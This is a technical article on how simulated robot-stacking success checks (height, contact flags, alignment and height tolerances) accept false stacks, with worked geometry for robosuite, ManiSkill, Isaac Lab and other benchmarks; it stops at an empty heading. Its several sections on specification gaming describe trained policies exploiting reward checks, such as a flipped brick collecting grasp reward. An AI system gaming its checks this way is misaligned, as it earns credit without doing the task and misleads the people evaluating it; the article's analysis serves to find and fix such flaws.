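# Success checks in robotic stacking: contact, alignment and stability tests, and the false stacks they accept

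## What a stacking check has to decide, and why height was not enough

Object stacking is a standard exercise in robot learning. A robot arm picks up one object, sets it on another and lets go. Much of the training takes place in a physics simulator, a program that computes how solid bodies move, touch and fall, because a learning robot needs thousands of attempts and a simulator can easily run many at a time. The simulator also records the exact position, orientation and speed of every object. The success check is a short piece of code that uses those values to decide whether a stack currently exists.

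The usual training method is reinforcement learning. A policy, today a neural network, takes in the state of the scene or a camera image of it and outputs the next motor command. After each command, the simulator advances a fraction of a second and the program calculates a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the total over one attempt, or episode: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the basic form of the method, the reward is the only information the policy gets about what the task is.

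With a sparse reward, the policy scores only when the success check passes. *Introduction to Task Building*, a tutorial for the widely used simulator ManiSkill, shows how little code this takes. The designer writes an "evaluate" function that the simulator runs at every time step. The sparse reward is +1 if the function reports success, −1 if it reports a failure the designer has defined, and 0 otherwise. In the tutorial's example, success means that the centre of a cube lies within a set radius of the centre of a goal. Sparse rewards are still used for large pretrained networks that turn images and instructions into robot motions. In the online training that *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes, each episode yields a single success or failure.

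With a sparse reward, a policy that starts out moving more or less at random will almost never build a stack by accident, so it has nothing to learn from. A shaped reward avoids this problem by also giving credit for partial progress, such as reaching for the object, lifting it or aligning it.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and finds success checks used for both grading and training. It rates rules written in advance as repeatable and as taking few resources to apply, but credible only where the written criteria represent the task. For stacking, the obvious first criterion is height, because an object on top of another is higher than it was on the table.

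### The flipped Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and the gripper had three more. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing on the full task from the sparse reward alone, so the team rewarded progress in stages, with 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for finishing the stack.

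The code used height to tell whether the arm had grasped the brick. In the published version, the brick counts as grasped once it is at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But height has to be measured at some point on the brick, and turning the brick over can raise that point even when the arm isn't holding it. The paper lists several failures that came up during design, including a policy that flipped the brick because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

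Popov and colleagues do not say which point on the brick they use to measure height. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the same laboratory, identifies it as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the thickness of the brick, without any lifting. The essay uses the case to introduce specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted.

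The 2017 paper attributes the mistake to the intermediate reward for grasping, which in the published version is a fixed amount above a height threshold. The essay instead gives the impression that height was the goal of the stacking task and that the reward grew with it. A brick lying upside down on the table does not meet the paper's condition for a stack, so the policy was collecting an intermediate reward without reaching the goal. At the published values, 0.25 a step for a whole episode comes to 37.5, against at most 150 for a stack that stood from the first step to the last. The smaller reward is still one that a policy can collect reliably before it has discovered stacking. The paper reports a related failure in which the policy held on to the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

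A better reference point may well have fixed the grasping reward. Height would still not be a sufficient test for a stack, because a brick can be at the right height while the fingers hold it there or while it rests on something else. Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

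The stacking check that Popov and colleagues published takes a different route. It marks the spot just above brick 2 where the centre of brick 1 would sit in a finished stack, and measures how far the actual centre is from that spot along three axes. The check passes if

|x| < Δx and |y| < Δy and |z| < Δz,

where x, y and z are the three displacements and the Δs are fixed limits. In effect the designers drew an invisible box around the right spot, and height supplies only one of its three dimensions. The box still tests nothing except where the centre of the brick is. It has no term for which way up the brick is, whether the fingers have let go, or whether the brick is moving.

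### When one object rests on another

*ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 20,000 simulated stacks for training computers to predict collapse, gives an exact physical rule for part of the question. An object that starts at rest on a level surface stays at rest if, and only if, its centre of mass is vertically above its support region. The support region is the area inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around all the points where the object touches what is beneath it. This is why nothing stands for long on a ball, where the support region is practically a point.

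Suppose a uniform cube 4 cm wide (the size of the cube in ManiSkill's tutorial) sits on an identical cube, with their sides parallel. If the upper cube is d mm off centre in a direction parallel to one side, its underside overlaps the top of the lower cube in a strip 40 − d mm wide, and its centre of mass is 20 − d mm from the edge over which it would fall. It therefore stands for any offset below 20 mm, which means as long as more than half of its underside rests on the lower cube.

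How firmly the upper cube stands depends on how far it must tilt to fall and how much energy that takes. When tilted, it pivots on the edge of the lower cube and falls once its centre of mass passes that edge. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Stability and Critical Angle of a Box* describes this point of balance for a single box. The centre of the upper cube is 20 mm above the pivot, so the critical tilt is the angle whose tangent is (20 − d)/20. The centre of mass must rise slightly to reach that angle, and the size of the rise determines how much energy a push must supply.

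| Offset of the upper cube | Centre of mass to the edge | Tilt at which it tips | Rise of the centre of mass before it tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 20 mm | 45° | 8.3 mm |
| 10 mm | 10 mm | 27° | 2.4 mm |
| 15 mm | 5 mm | 14° | 0.6 mm |
| 19 mm | 1 mm | 2.9° | 0.025 mm |

A cube 19 mm off centre satisfies the rule of rest, as a centred one does, but it tips after a tilt of about 3 degrees, and knocking it over takes roughly 1/330 of the energy. If the whole table tilted, a centred cube would usually slide off well before reaching its tipping angle of 45 degrees, whereas almost any surface has enough friction to stop a cube sliding at 3 degrees. Both cubes have their centres 60 mm above the table, so measuring height cannot distinguish them.

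### Precarious, leaning and adjacent placements

The cube at 19 mm is precarious because it stands with only a small margin. *Maximum overhang* (2007), a study of how far a pile of blocks can project beyond the edge of a table, describes a stack as balanced if some set of forces between the blocks keeps every block in equilibrium, and as stable only if it also stays balanced after any sufficiently small displacement of the blocks. By these definitions, our upper cube is balanced but unstable at exactly 20 mm, and stable at 19 mm. However, a "sufficiently small" displacement can be arbitrarily small, and a robot's gripper may move the cube further if it brushes past while withdrawing. A practical test therefore needs a minimum margin. *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Structural Anastylosis from Block Collapse Dynamics* (2026), which simulates the collapse of block structures, measures the margin as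 the smallest horizontal distance from the centre of mass to an edge of the support region, the quantity in the table's second column. How many millimetres are enough depends on what will happen to the stack afterwards, so the minimum can't be determined from geometry alone.

In a leaning placement, the upper object is tilted and something other than the lower object carries part of its weight, such as a gripper finger, a wall, the table or a third block. Without that support, the object falls. A height check catches some of these placements. If a 4 cm cube has one edge on the table and its side against another cube, its centre is at most 28 mm above the table, far below the 60 mm of a correctly stacked cube. The check is much worse at catching a cube that stands on one edge on top of the lower cube while a finger props up the other side. At a tilt of 10 degrees, that cube's centre is only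 about 3 mm higher than if it lay flat.

Adjacent objects sit side by side, with neither on top. Two 4 cm cubes pushed together on a table touch over a whole face, and their centres are 40 mm apart horizontally and at the same height. A height check is enough to reject them. Another way to exclude them is to count the objects touching the table. *IMBench* (2026), a set of robot manipulation tasks, sets the goal of stacking three to five objects of mixed shapes so that exactly one touches the table. Two adjacent objects fail this condition because both touch the table. On its own, the condition would still pass a cube that the gripper holds in mid-air.

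Few people would call an adjacent or propped-up object stacked. Precarious objects are more debatable, and designers can also define "stack" differently. In *dm_control* (2020), a DeepMind software package for simulated control problems, the bricks have studs and can snap together. The stacking tasks require this, but the "place_brick" task gives the maximum reward for a brick that merely sits on top of another.

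### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence that a success check is faulty is an observed exploit, a wrong outcome that a trained policy was seen to produce. The flipped brick is one example, though it exploited the test for a grasp, not the test for a stack. Exploits still occur with newer methods. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on the scores of a neural network that judges camera images, and stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in one arrangement of the objects.

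A state is accepted on paper if reading the check and working out the geometry shows that it passes. The box test of Popov and colleagues, for example, accepts on paper a brick that the fingers are still holding in the right spot. Training might never lead to that state, since a loophole may be harder to reach than a real stack. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also builds the suspect state in the simulator, with the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the original check on it. This rules out a misreading of the code and shows that the state is physically possible, but finding out whether trained policies end up in it takes a separate measurement.

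The weakest evidence is a condition that designers added as a precaution, without reporting any incident that prompted it. Popov and colleagues define their box in the coordinates of brick 2, so that it moves and turns with that brick, because, they explain, brick 2 is free to move. They presumably foresaw trouble with a fixed box, but they do not say that any policy caused it.

### False successes and false failures

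A success check can accept a state that a person would not call a stack (a false success) or reject a sound stack (a false failure). Song and colleagues call these errors phantom success and silent failure, and found 40 defects of the first kind and 21 of the second in three collections of simulated tasks. They trace the problem to designers testing their checks mostly on expert demonstrations, which show only that the check accepts one good way of doing the task.

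Both errors occur with trained policies. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that put a shoe on a mat, as instructed, but failed because the toe pointed the wrong way. The instruction had not mentioned direction. In another task, a policy knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it. The bottle rolled into the target region for the dustbin, and the check recorded a success.

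When a check compares a measurement with a limit, tightening the limit to reject more precarious stacks also rejects more stable ones. Suppose the check for the two 4 cm cubes looks only at the horizontal offset. With a limit of 19.5 mm, it passes nearly every cube that can stand, including those that a touch would topple. Lowering the limit to 5 mm excludes all the precarious cubes, but the check then also fails a cube that is 10 mm off centre and would survive a tilt of 27 degrees.

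The two errors harm training differently. False failures make the reward rarer, which slows or stalls learning. A false success rewards an outcome that isn't a real stack, and if that outcome is easier to reach, training will tend to settle on it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a stronger algorithm may find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so a check that has worked for years can start to fail when the algorithm improves.

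A cube resting on another cube has the same offset and height as one that the fingers hold in the same place, so no limits on those two numbers can tell them apart. The check has to measure something else, and the easiest option is the simulator's record of which bodies are touching.

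## Contact flags: counting two touching objects as a stack

A physics simulator must detect which bodies touch before it can compute the forces between them, so a contact flag takes the designer almost no extra work. The Stack task in robosuite, an open-source collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, requires an arm to place a red cube on a green one. The task runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robot learning, and its success check relies on contact flags.

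### How a simulator finds contacts

At every step, an engine of this kind first discards the pairs of bodies that are clearly too far apart to touch. It then compares the exact shapes of the remaining pairs and lists the points where their surfaces meet or slightly overlap. Each entry identifies the two shapes and gives the point's position, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces, and the depth of the overlap. The engine uses these entries to calculate the forces that keep the bodies from passing through each other. A designer can also set a margin so that the engine lists a contact slightly before the surfaces meet.

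A contact flag is true if the list has at least one entry for a given pair of bodies, and it leaves out everything else in the entry. It is therefore true both when one cube lies flat on another and when two cubes touch side by side on a table. In the first case, the list usually has several points on the horizontal face between the cubes, and the upward forces at those points add up to the weight of the upper cube. In the second, the contact points are on a vertical face, and the forces there may be close to zero.

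The flag also doesn't show how much weight the lower object carries. If a gripper lowers a cube until it just touches the cube below, the flag is already true even though the fingers still hold nearly all of the weight. The physics engine has the contact forces, and some checks use them. To decide whether a gripper holds an object, *RoboMorpher* (2026), a study of policies that work across different robot bodies, requires contact on the inner surfaces of both fingers, from opposing directions, with at least 0.5 newtons of force on each. These conditions must hold for 15 physics steps in a row, or 0.06 seconds. Stacking checks are seldom this strict. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which AI coding agents rebuild filmed scenes as simulations, states that its stacking tests do not measure the force between objects.

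A designer can often do without the force measurement by checking what else the upper object touches. The forces on an object at rest cancel out, so if the upper object is still and touches only the lower one, the lower one must be carrying all of its weight. The upper object's centre of mass must also lie above the support region. A check can therefore establish support by confirming that the upper object is still, that the flag for its contact with the lower object is true, and that the flags for its contact with the table, gripper and anything else are false.

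### The reward in robosuite's Stack task

robosuite offers the task with either a sparse or a shaped reward. The shaped version has five components:

| Component | Reward per step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0 to 0.25 | Rises as the gripper nears the red cube |
| Grasping | 0.25 | The gripper holds the cube |
| Lifting | 1 | The cube is off the table |
| Aligning | 0 to 0.5 | Rises as one cube comes over the other |
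| Stacking | 2 | The red cube is stacked on the green one |

The program doesn't add up all five. It forms three totals and pays the largest:

r = max(reaching + grasping, lifting + aligning, stacking)

The three totals can reach 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The sparse version counts only the stacking component. The program then rescales the result in both versions, so that a finished stack scores 1 per step with the default settings.

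An episode continues after the check passes. According to robosuite's guide to its environments, the simulation always runs for a fixed number of steps, by default 1,000 at 20 per second. The policy therefore keeps receiving reward for a stack only while the stack stands. This encourages the policy to build stacks that last, even though the check covers only one instant at a time.

The same arrangement makes letting go risky. A policy that holds the red cube steadily above the green one can collect almost 1.5 per step, three quarters of the maximum. If it lets go and the stack stands, it earns 2 per step. Suppose that after a failed release it earns 0.5 per step for the rest of the episode. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a release with probability p of success yields an average of 2p + 0.5(1 − p) per step, which exceeds 1.5 only if p is above two thirds. That threshold is lower if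 the policy can pick the cube up again. The arm that Popov and colleagues trained was in a similar situation when it kept hold of its brick.

### The condition for "stacked"

The documentation describes the stacking component only as non-zero "if cube is stacked on other cube". The working definition is in the task's source file, stack.py. As the file stood in 2025, the red cube counted as stacked when three conditions held together:

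- its centre was more than 40 mm above the tabletop;
- the gripper was not grasping it;
- it was touching the green cube.

The red cube was 40 mm wide and the green cube 50 mm, so in a correct stack the centre of the red cube is 70 mm above the table. The gripper counted as grasping the cube when both finger pads touched it. Later releases may have changed the sizes or the margin, which would change the results below.

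Alignment earns a reward of up to 0.5 while the arm is carrying the cube, but the final test doesn't check it. The test measures the red cube's height relative to the table, not the other cube, and the contact flag is the only condition that involves both cubes. The table below applies the three conditions to placements that a person would reject or at least question.

| Placement of the red cube | Height of its centre | Result |
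|---|---|---|
| On the table, side against the green cube | 20 mm | Rejected: too low |
| One edge or corner on the table, leaning on the green cube | at most 35 mm | Rejected: too low |
| On top, with both fingers gripping it | 70 mm | Rejected: grasped |
| On top and tilted by 10 degrees, with one finger propping it up | 73 mm | Accepted |
| Off the table, pressed against the green cube's side by one finger | above 40 mm | Accepted |
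| On top, 24 mm off centre, standing freely | 70 mm | Accepted |
| Falling past the green cube and scraping its side | passing from 70 to 40 mm | Accepted briefly |

All the acceptances in the table are acceptances on paper.

#### Cubes that touch the table

The height condition rules out adjacent and leaning cubes completely. The centre of a cube touching the table can't be higher above it than half the cube's longest diagonal, whatever the cube's orientation. For a 40 mm cube this is 34.6 mm, about 5 mm less than the margin.

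This protection depends on the size of the cube. If a designer enlarged the red cube to 50 mm and kept the old margin, a cube standing on one corner and leaning against its neighbour would pass, because half of its longest diagonal is 43.3 mm. The margin can also cause false failures. If a tile 15 mm thick replaced the green cube, the check would reject a perfectly placed red cube, because its centre would be only 35 mm above the table.

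#### Cubes that one finger supports

The grasp condition excludes a cube that the gripper is pinching normally, but not one that leans on a single finger, because contact with one finger doesn't count as a grasp. The tilted cube in the table is probably the easiest of these states to reach. If the arm sets the cube down too far off centre and begins to open the gripper, the cube starts to tip and may come to rest against the outer finger. The check then passes for as long as the finger stays there.

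A red cube pressed by a finger against the green cube's side looks much less like a stack, but it can stay up. Suppose both cubes have the same density and all surfaces have a friction coefficient of 1, robosuite's default for the table. Friction on two opposite faces then supports the red cube if the finger pushes with at least half the cube's weight. The green cube, which is about twice as heavy, starts to slide only at a push of roughly two and a half times the red cube's weight. This range of forces is wide, but the position is hard to reach. One finger can't drag the red cube up from the table, because friction against the green cube resists the movement as strongly as friction at the finger drives it. A policy would have to carry the cube to the right height and then change its hold without dropping it, which is surely harder than putting the cube on top.

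A more demanding grasp test would make this check looser, because the check passes only if the grasp test fails. Two fingers that press with 0.4 newtons each can hold up a red cube with the density of water, which weighs about 0.63 newtons, if the friction coefficient is 1. This force is too weak to count as a grasp by the standard that *RoboMorpher* applies to lifting, so a check that required only "no grasp" in that sense would treat the cube as released. For its stacking task, *RoboMorpher* instead requires the gripper to open. The strictest version of the condition is that no part of the robot touches the upper object.

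#### Overhanging and falling cubes

The top of the green cube is a 50 mm square. A red cube stays up as long as its centre is above that square, so it can be offset by up to 25 mm parallel to a side or 35 mm along a diagonal. The check accepts every such position. A cube offset by 24 mm parallel to a side is 1 mm from falling, but it earns the same 2 per step as a centred cube. The centred cube earns more only if the other one falls before the episode ends.

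*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes the task as having a placement tolerance of about 2 cm. The three conditions contain no such limit, so the tolerance must come mainly from gravity, which makes a cube placed much further out fall off. Kumar had a language model write the program that controlled the arm, study images and logs of each attempt, and rewrite the program. Every attempt failed while the cube positions estimated from camera images were off by 5 to 8 cm. Once the model had reduced the errors to 1.4 cm for the red cube and 1.9 cm for the green one, 70% of attempts succeeded. If those two errors were independent, they would combine to about 2.4 cm, close to the 2.5 cm at which a cube falls.

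The twentieth version of the program reached a 91% success rate. In the remaining attempts, the fingers hit the green cube on the way down and pushed it out of place, and the stack did not hold. Kumar mentions no false successes. This is weak evidence for the check, because the language model was used to correct visible mistakes in placing a cube, whereas reinforcement learning trains a policy to do whatever the check rewards.

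The reward from a falling cube is too small to matter much in training. Free fall from 70 mm to 40 mm takes about 0.08 seconds, so at 20 steps per second the check runs only once or twice during the fall. That yields at most two steps of reward out of a possible 1,000. A false pass matters more in an evaluation that counts an attempt as successful if the check passes at any single step.

### Checks that rule out other contacts

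*Learning from Guided Play* (2021), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, defines a stack by contacts alone. The check requires that the simulator, PyBullet, reports contact between a blue block and a green one, and that the blue block is "*not* in contact with both the tray and the gripper". The tray is the surface the blocks lie on.

That wording could describe two different checks, but it probably means that the blue block must touch neither the tray nor the gripper. This check rejects adjacent blocks and blocks leaning on the tray, and it needs no height margin based on block size. It also rejects a block held up by a single finger, which robosuite's grasp condition accepts. It still accepts a block with a large overhang, or one that touches the green block for an instant while falling.

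If a programmer took the words literally, the check would fail only when the block touched the tray and the gripper at the same time. Two blocks side by side on the tray would pass as soon as the gripper moved away, and a block held in the air against the green one would pass too. The two versions differ only in whether the code uses "and" or "or". A demonstration of correct stacking wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a properly stacked block touches neither the tray nor the gripper once the gripper has withdrawn, so it passes both versions of the check.

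As in robosuite, the shaped reward in *Learning from Guided Play* includes information that the success check leaves out. One term depends on the distance between the blue block and the spot above the green one, and others reward opening the gripper and moving it away once the block is stacked. Training on this reward pushes a policy towards a centred stack. A policy that is trained on the sparse reward, or only evaluated with the success check, gets no such guidance.

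In RoboEval, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the description of the *Stack Two Cubes* task requires the lower cube to rest on the tabletop and the upper cube to rest on the lower one, and it forbids both cubes from touching the table at the same time. This last condition rejects every adjacent pair and every cube that leans with an edge on the table, whatever the size of the cubes. The height margin in robosuite rejects these cases only when the cubes are small enough to fit under it.

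The description has no separate condition for the gripper, so whether a held cube can pass depends on how the code tests that the upper cube "rests on" the lower one. If the code uses a contact flag for this, the check on paper accepts an upper cube that touches the lower one while an arm is still holding it. Two arms would naturally pass through this state while stacking. RoboEval lists one arm holding its cube at the first stage and both cubes held at the second, so an arm that lowers its cube onto the other will touch it before letting go.

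### Checks that combine contact with position

A contact flag doesn't show whether an object is touching the top of another or its side, so the obvious addition is a test of the upper object's position. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark of everyday reasoning for robots, includes a task where the robot stacks blocks 2 to 8 cm wide in order of size. For each pair, the program verifies that the smaller block is immediately above the larger one "by both a contact check and a fallback geometric check".

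The word "both" suggests that a pair must pass the two tests, while "fallback" suggests that the geometric test takes over when the contact test fails. A fallback is useful because a resting object in a simulator can bounce slightly and lose contact for a step, causing a check that relies on the contact flag to report a false failure. But if passing either test were enough, a small block standing next to a larger one on the table could pass on contact alone. A safer check would always require the correct geometry but tolerate a brief loss of contact.

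To grade their policies, by contrast, Luo and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if, for its last three control steps, the cube is within 6 mm of the right position and 12 mm of the right height, tilted by no more than 20 degrees, in contact with the wooden block beneath it, and free of the gripper. The position limit rejects a cube pressed against the block's side, which a contact flag would accept. The contact flag rejects a cube that is still 10 mm above the block, which the height limit would accept. Requiring no contact with the gripper rules out cubes propped up by one finger, whatever their tilt.

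Some designers don't check for contact between the objects. *RoboMorpher*'s stacking check compares the upper block's position with a target above the lower block and requires the gripper to open. It allows 12 mm of error in height, so a block released 10 mm too high passes before it lands. The reward code for FrankaCubeStack, a similar task in the simulator Isaac Gym, also uses distances. As reprinted in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), the code requires the upper cube to be within 20 mm of its target height and the hand to be more than 40 mm from the cube. Distance from the hand is a reasonable sign of release, but it is measured to a single point on the hand and doesn't show whether a fingertip is still touching the cube.

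Adding more contact flags to any of these checks would not exclude the cube that stands 24 mm off centre, because it touches only the cube below, just as a centred cube does. To tell these cases apart, a check has to measure the distance between the centres of the upper and lower cubes and set a limit.

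## Relative position: alignment tolerances and height bands

StackCube-v1, ManiSkill's basic stacking task, sets a limit of this kind. An arm picks up a red cube, places it on a green one and lets go. Both cubes are 40 mm wide. The success check, in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, subtracts the position of the green cube's centre from that of the red cube's and applies two tests to the difference:

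√(x² + y²) ≤ √(20² + 20²) + 5 ≈ 33.3 mm

|z − 40| ≤ 5 mm

Here x and y are the horizontal displacements and z is the vertical one. The first line is the alignment tolerance and the second is the height band. The red cube must also be nearly still, and the gripper must not be holding it. Unlike robosuite's check, which measures height from the table, this one measures it from the green cube, so it would still work if the stack stood on a tray.

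### A tolerance wider than the cube

The term √(20² + 20²), about 28.3 mm, is the distance from the center of the green cube's top face to a corner. The formula therefore defines a circle that extends 5 mm beyond the four corners.

A red cube lying flat can stand unsupported up to 20 mm off centre towards a side or 28.3 mm towards a corner, whichever way it is turned. All of these positions are inside the circle, so the horizontal test accepts every free-standing stack, even one that is a millimetre from falling. The circle has an area of about 3,480 mm² and the lower cube's top only 1,600 mm², so a lone cube would topple across more than half of the accepted area. The height band rejects a toppling cube once its centre has dropped by 5 mm, and the test for stillness can also reject it.

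ManiSkill's description of the task gives a tighter limit than the code, "to within half of the cube size", presumably 20 mm for these cubes. A check with that limit as a radius would reject about a fifth of the positions in which a cube can stand, all of them near the corners of the lower cube. It would still accept a precarious cube 19 mm off centre towards a side.

The wide limit still rejects a cube that a finger is pressing against the green cube's side, a state that robosuite's check accepts in principle. Two upright 40 mm cubes touching side to side have their centres at least 40 mm apart, 7 mm over the limit. The limit also causes no false failures among upright cubes. It is reasonable if "stacked" only means that the cube stays up unaided, since a cube placed too far off centre will fall, but it is far too generous if the stack has to survive a bump or carry a third cube.

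ManiSkill's shaped reward does not directly favour precision within 33 mm of the centre. While the gripper holds the red cube, the reward is 4 plus an amount between 0 and 1 that grows as the cube approaches the spot directly above the green one. Once the cube passes both position tests, the reward is instead between 6 and 7, depending on how far the fingers have opened and how still the cube is. A finished stack receives 8. Poor placement therefore lowers the reward only if the cube falls after release. The same horizontal formula appears in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_stack_cube*, a two-arm version of the task.

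### How much tilt the height band allows

The check does not use the red cube's orientation, so it detects a tilt only if the tilt moves the cube's centre too far up, down or sideways.

Suppose the red cube stands on one of its bottom edges on top of the green cube, while a fingertip props up the opposite side. Let h be half the cube's width and t the angle of tilt. The centre is h above the green cube's top when the red cube lies flat, and h(cos t + sin t) above it when tilted. The height band accepts the cube if

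h(cos t + sin t − 1) ≤ 5 mm.

With h = 20 mm this becomes cos t + sin t ≤ 1.25. The left side equals √2 sin(t + 45°), so the largest tilt that passes is about 17 degrees. At that angle the raised edge is nearly 12 mm above the green cube, which leaves room for a fairly thick fingertip. A cube propped on one corner rises faster as it tilts, so its limit is about 11 degrees.

These limits apply only if the whole red cube is above the green cube's top. A cube that hangs over the side can tilt much further and still pass, because part of it drops while another part rises. For example, the red cube might slope outwards at 45 degrees, with its underside resting across one of the green cube's top edges. If the line of contact is 10 mm further out than the middle of the underside, the red cube's centre is 27 mm from the green cube's centre horizontally and 41 mm above it. The red cube passes both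 position tests, although 45 degrees is the most a cube can tilt in that direction before it counts as leaning towards its next face.

That cube would fall on its own, but one finger can hold it in place by pressing squarely on the middle of its outer face. A force of about a third of the cube's weight is enough if the friction coefficient is at least 0.5. If the finger doesn't move, the cube passes the stillness test. It also passes the grasp test if contact with one finger doesn't count as a grasp. Both propped cubes are only theoretical false successes, and a flat placement would probably be easier for a policy than either.

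Testing the tilt directly takes one more line of code, which finds the smallest angle between the vertical and any of the cube's axes and compares it with a limit. Luo and colleagues use a limit of 20 degrees, which would reject the cube hanging over the side but accept the cube propped up at 17 degrees. Their separate rule against contact with the gripper would reject the propped-up cube.

### Five checks compared by size of object

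A tolerance in millimetres is hard to interpret without the size of the objects. For two equal upright cubes, a useful measure is the horizontal limit divided by half a cube's width. If this ratio is below 1, every accepted cube has its centre over the lower one. Above 1.41 (the square root of 2), the limit excludes no cube that could balance on the lower one. At 2, the limit also accepts a cube standing beside the other, so only the height test can distinguish a stack from two cubes side by side.

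The source code of other tasks covers much of this range. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, contains a copy of NVIDIA's FrankaCubeStack. *Isaac Lab Teleoperation and Data Collection Workflow*, a tutorial, reprints two stacking functions from Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, and changes only the gripper code. stable_worldmodel adapts the cube tasks of OGBench, a benchmark in which the robot must reproduce a given goal state.

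| Check | Cube widths | Horizontal limit | Limit ÷ half-width of lower cube | Height condition | Flat, side by side on the table | Standing, but close to falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube-v1 | 40 on 40 mm | 33 mm | 1.7 | Centres 35 to 45 mm apart | Rejected | Accepted |
| FrankaCubeStack | 50 on 70 mm | 20 mm | 0.6 | Upper centre 75 to 115 mm above the table | Rejected | Rejected |
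| Isaac Lab, "cubes_stacked" | about 41 or 47 mm | 40 mm | 2.0 or 1.7 | Upper centre higher, by less than 51.8 mm | Rejected, perhaps narrowly | Accepted |
| Isaac Lab, "object_stacked" | about 41 or 47 mm | 50 mm | 2.5 or 2.1 | Centres less than 51.8 mm apart, in either order | Accepted | Accepted |
| OGBench cubes, adapted | 40 on 40 mm | 40 mm from a target point, in any direction | 2.0 | Part of the same limit | Rejected, by almost nothing | Accepted |

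#### FrankaCubeStack

FrankaCubeStack is the only one of the five that excludes precarious cubes. An accepted upright cube has its centre at least 15 mm inside the edge of the lower cube and can tilt by about 31 degrees before it tips over. FrankaCubeStack also rejects some stable stacks, such as one with the upper cube 25 mm off centre, which would stand quite firmly.

Its height band, by contrast, is very loose. When a 50 mm cube balances on one corner, its centre is 18 mm higher than when it lies flat, so a band of 20 mm either way accepts a cube on top of the other in any orientation. The check relies on the distance between the hand and the cube to exclude cubes the robot is still supporting.

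At least one user's trained policies seem not to have met that condition. *Benchmarking `FrankaCubeStack` and `FrankaCabinet` Questions* (2022), a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the Franka arm's stacking as good, "assuming the Franka does not need to let go of the cube". If those policies kept holding the cube, the check would have rejected their stacks, and they were receiving only the shaped reward for lifting and aligning.

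#### Isaac Lab

Both Isaac Lab functions subtract an expected 46.8 mm from the vertical distance between the centres and require the result to be less than 5 mm. They don't take the absolute value, so the check sets an upper limit on the distance but no lower limit. For example, a vertical distance of zero passes because the result is −46.8 mm.

"object_stacked" has no other check that rules out cubes at the same level. Two cubes side by side on the table have centres less than 50 mm apart, so the function reports a stack as soon as the gripper is fully open. It also reports one if the cubes are in the wrong order, with the intended upper cube underneath. The function is in the observations file, which supplies information about the scene, and it does not decide when the task is complete.

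"cubes_stacked" also requires the upper cube's centre to be higher, but a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. In practice, the 40 mm limit on the horizontal distance between centres is what rejects adjacent cubes. The margin depends on the cubes' width, which the function does not specify. The configuration in Isaac Lab (2026) starts the cubes with their centres at a height of 20.3 mm, which suggests a width of about 41 mm, whereas the expected vertical distance of 46.8 mm would fit a cube about 47 mm wide. Adjacent cubes would exceed the limit by less than a millimetre at the smaller width and by about 7 mm at the larger.

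The cube's width also affects how far it can tilt and still pass. A 47 mm cube propped up on its bottom edge can tilt by about 14 degrees. A 41 mm cube can tilt by any amount, because the top of the height band is then about 11 mm above the height of a correctly placed cube.

These details matter for training as well as for collecting demonstrations. RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab* describes an Isaac Lab task in which a robot stacks a red cube on a blue one and then a green cube on the red one, with a sparse reward of 0 or 1. If that reward comes from "cubes_stacked", as seems likely, the policy gets no other guidance on where the cubes should go.

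#### Distance to a target point

The adapted OGBench check gives each cube a fixed target point, and the task succeeds when every cube's centre is within 40 mm of its own target. For a stack of two, the targets are 20 mm and 60 mm above the table, one directly over the other. The check doesn't compare the cubes' positions with each other. It also has no condition for the gripper or for motion, so it accepts a cube that the robot is still holding near its target.

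The tolerance equals the distance between the two targets, 40 mm, so the check barely excludes cubes that never left the table. A cube lying flat directly below the upper target is exactly 40 mm from it, and any tilt raises the cube's centre and brings it within range.

Suppose a second cube has one edge on the table and leans against the first at 30 degrees. Its centre is 27 mm above the table, and the two centres are 47 mm apart horizontally. If the first cube is 30 mm to one side of its target and the leaning cube is 17 mm to the other side, their distances from the targets are 30 mm and 37 mm, so both count as placed. With ordinary friction, the leaning cube stays there without the robot holding it. The rule in *Stack Two Cubes* that both cubes can't be touching the table would reject this false success.

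The simplest fix is a narrower tolerance. At 15 mm, a cube on the table could not reach the upper target in any orientation, since even when balanced on one corner, a 40 mm cube has its centre 25 mm below that target. But because the targets would still be fixed, a perfect stack built 20 mm to one side would fail, even though its cubes were correctly positioned relative to each other.

The stack_blocks task in RLBench, another collection of simulated tasks, also tests position in the room, using an invisible detection volume that registers the blocks inside it. If the volume extends down to the table and is wide enough for two blocks, it can register a pair standing side by side. A narrower volume prevents this but rejects sound stacks that are slightly out of place.

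### When sizes change

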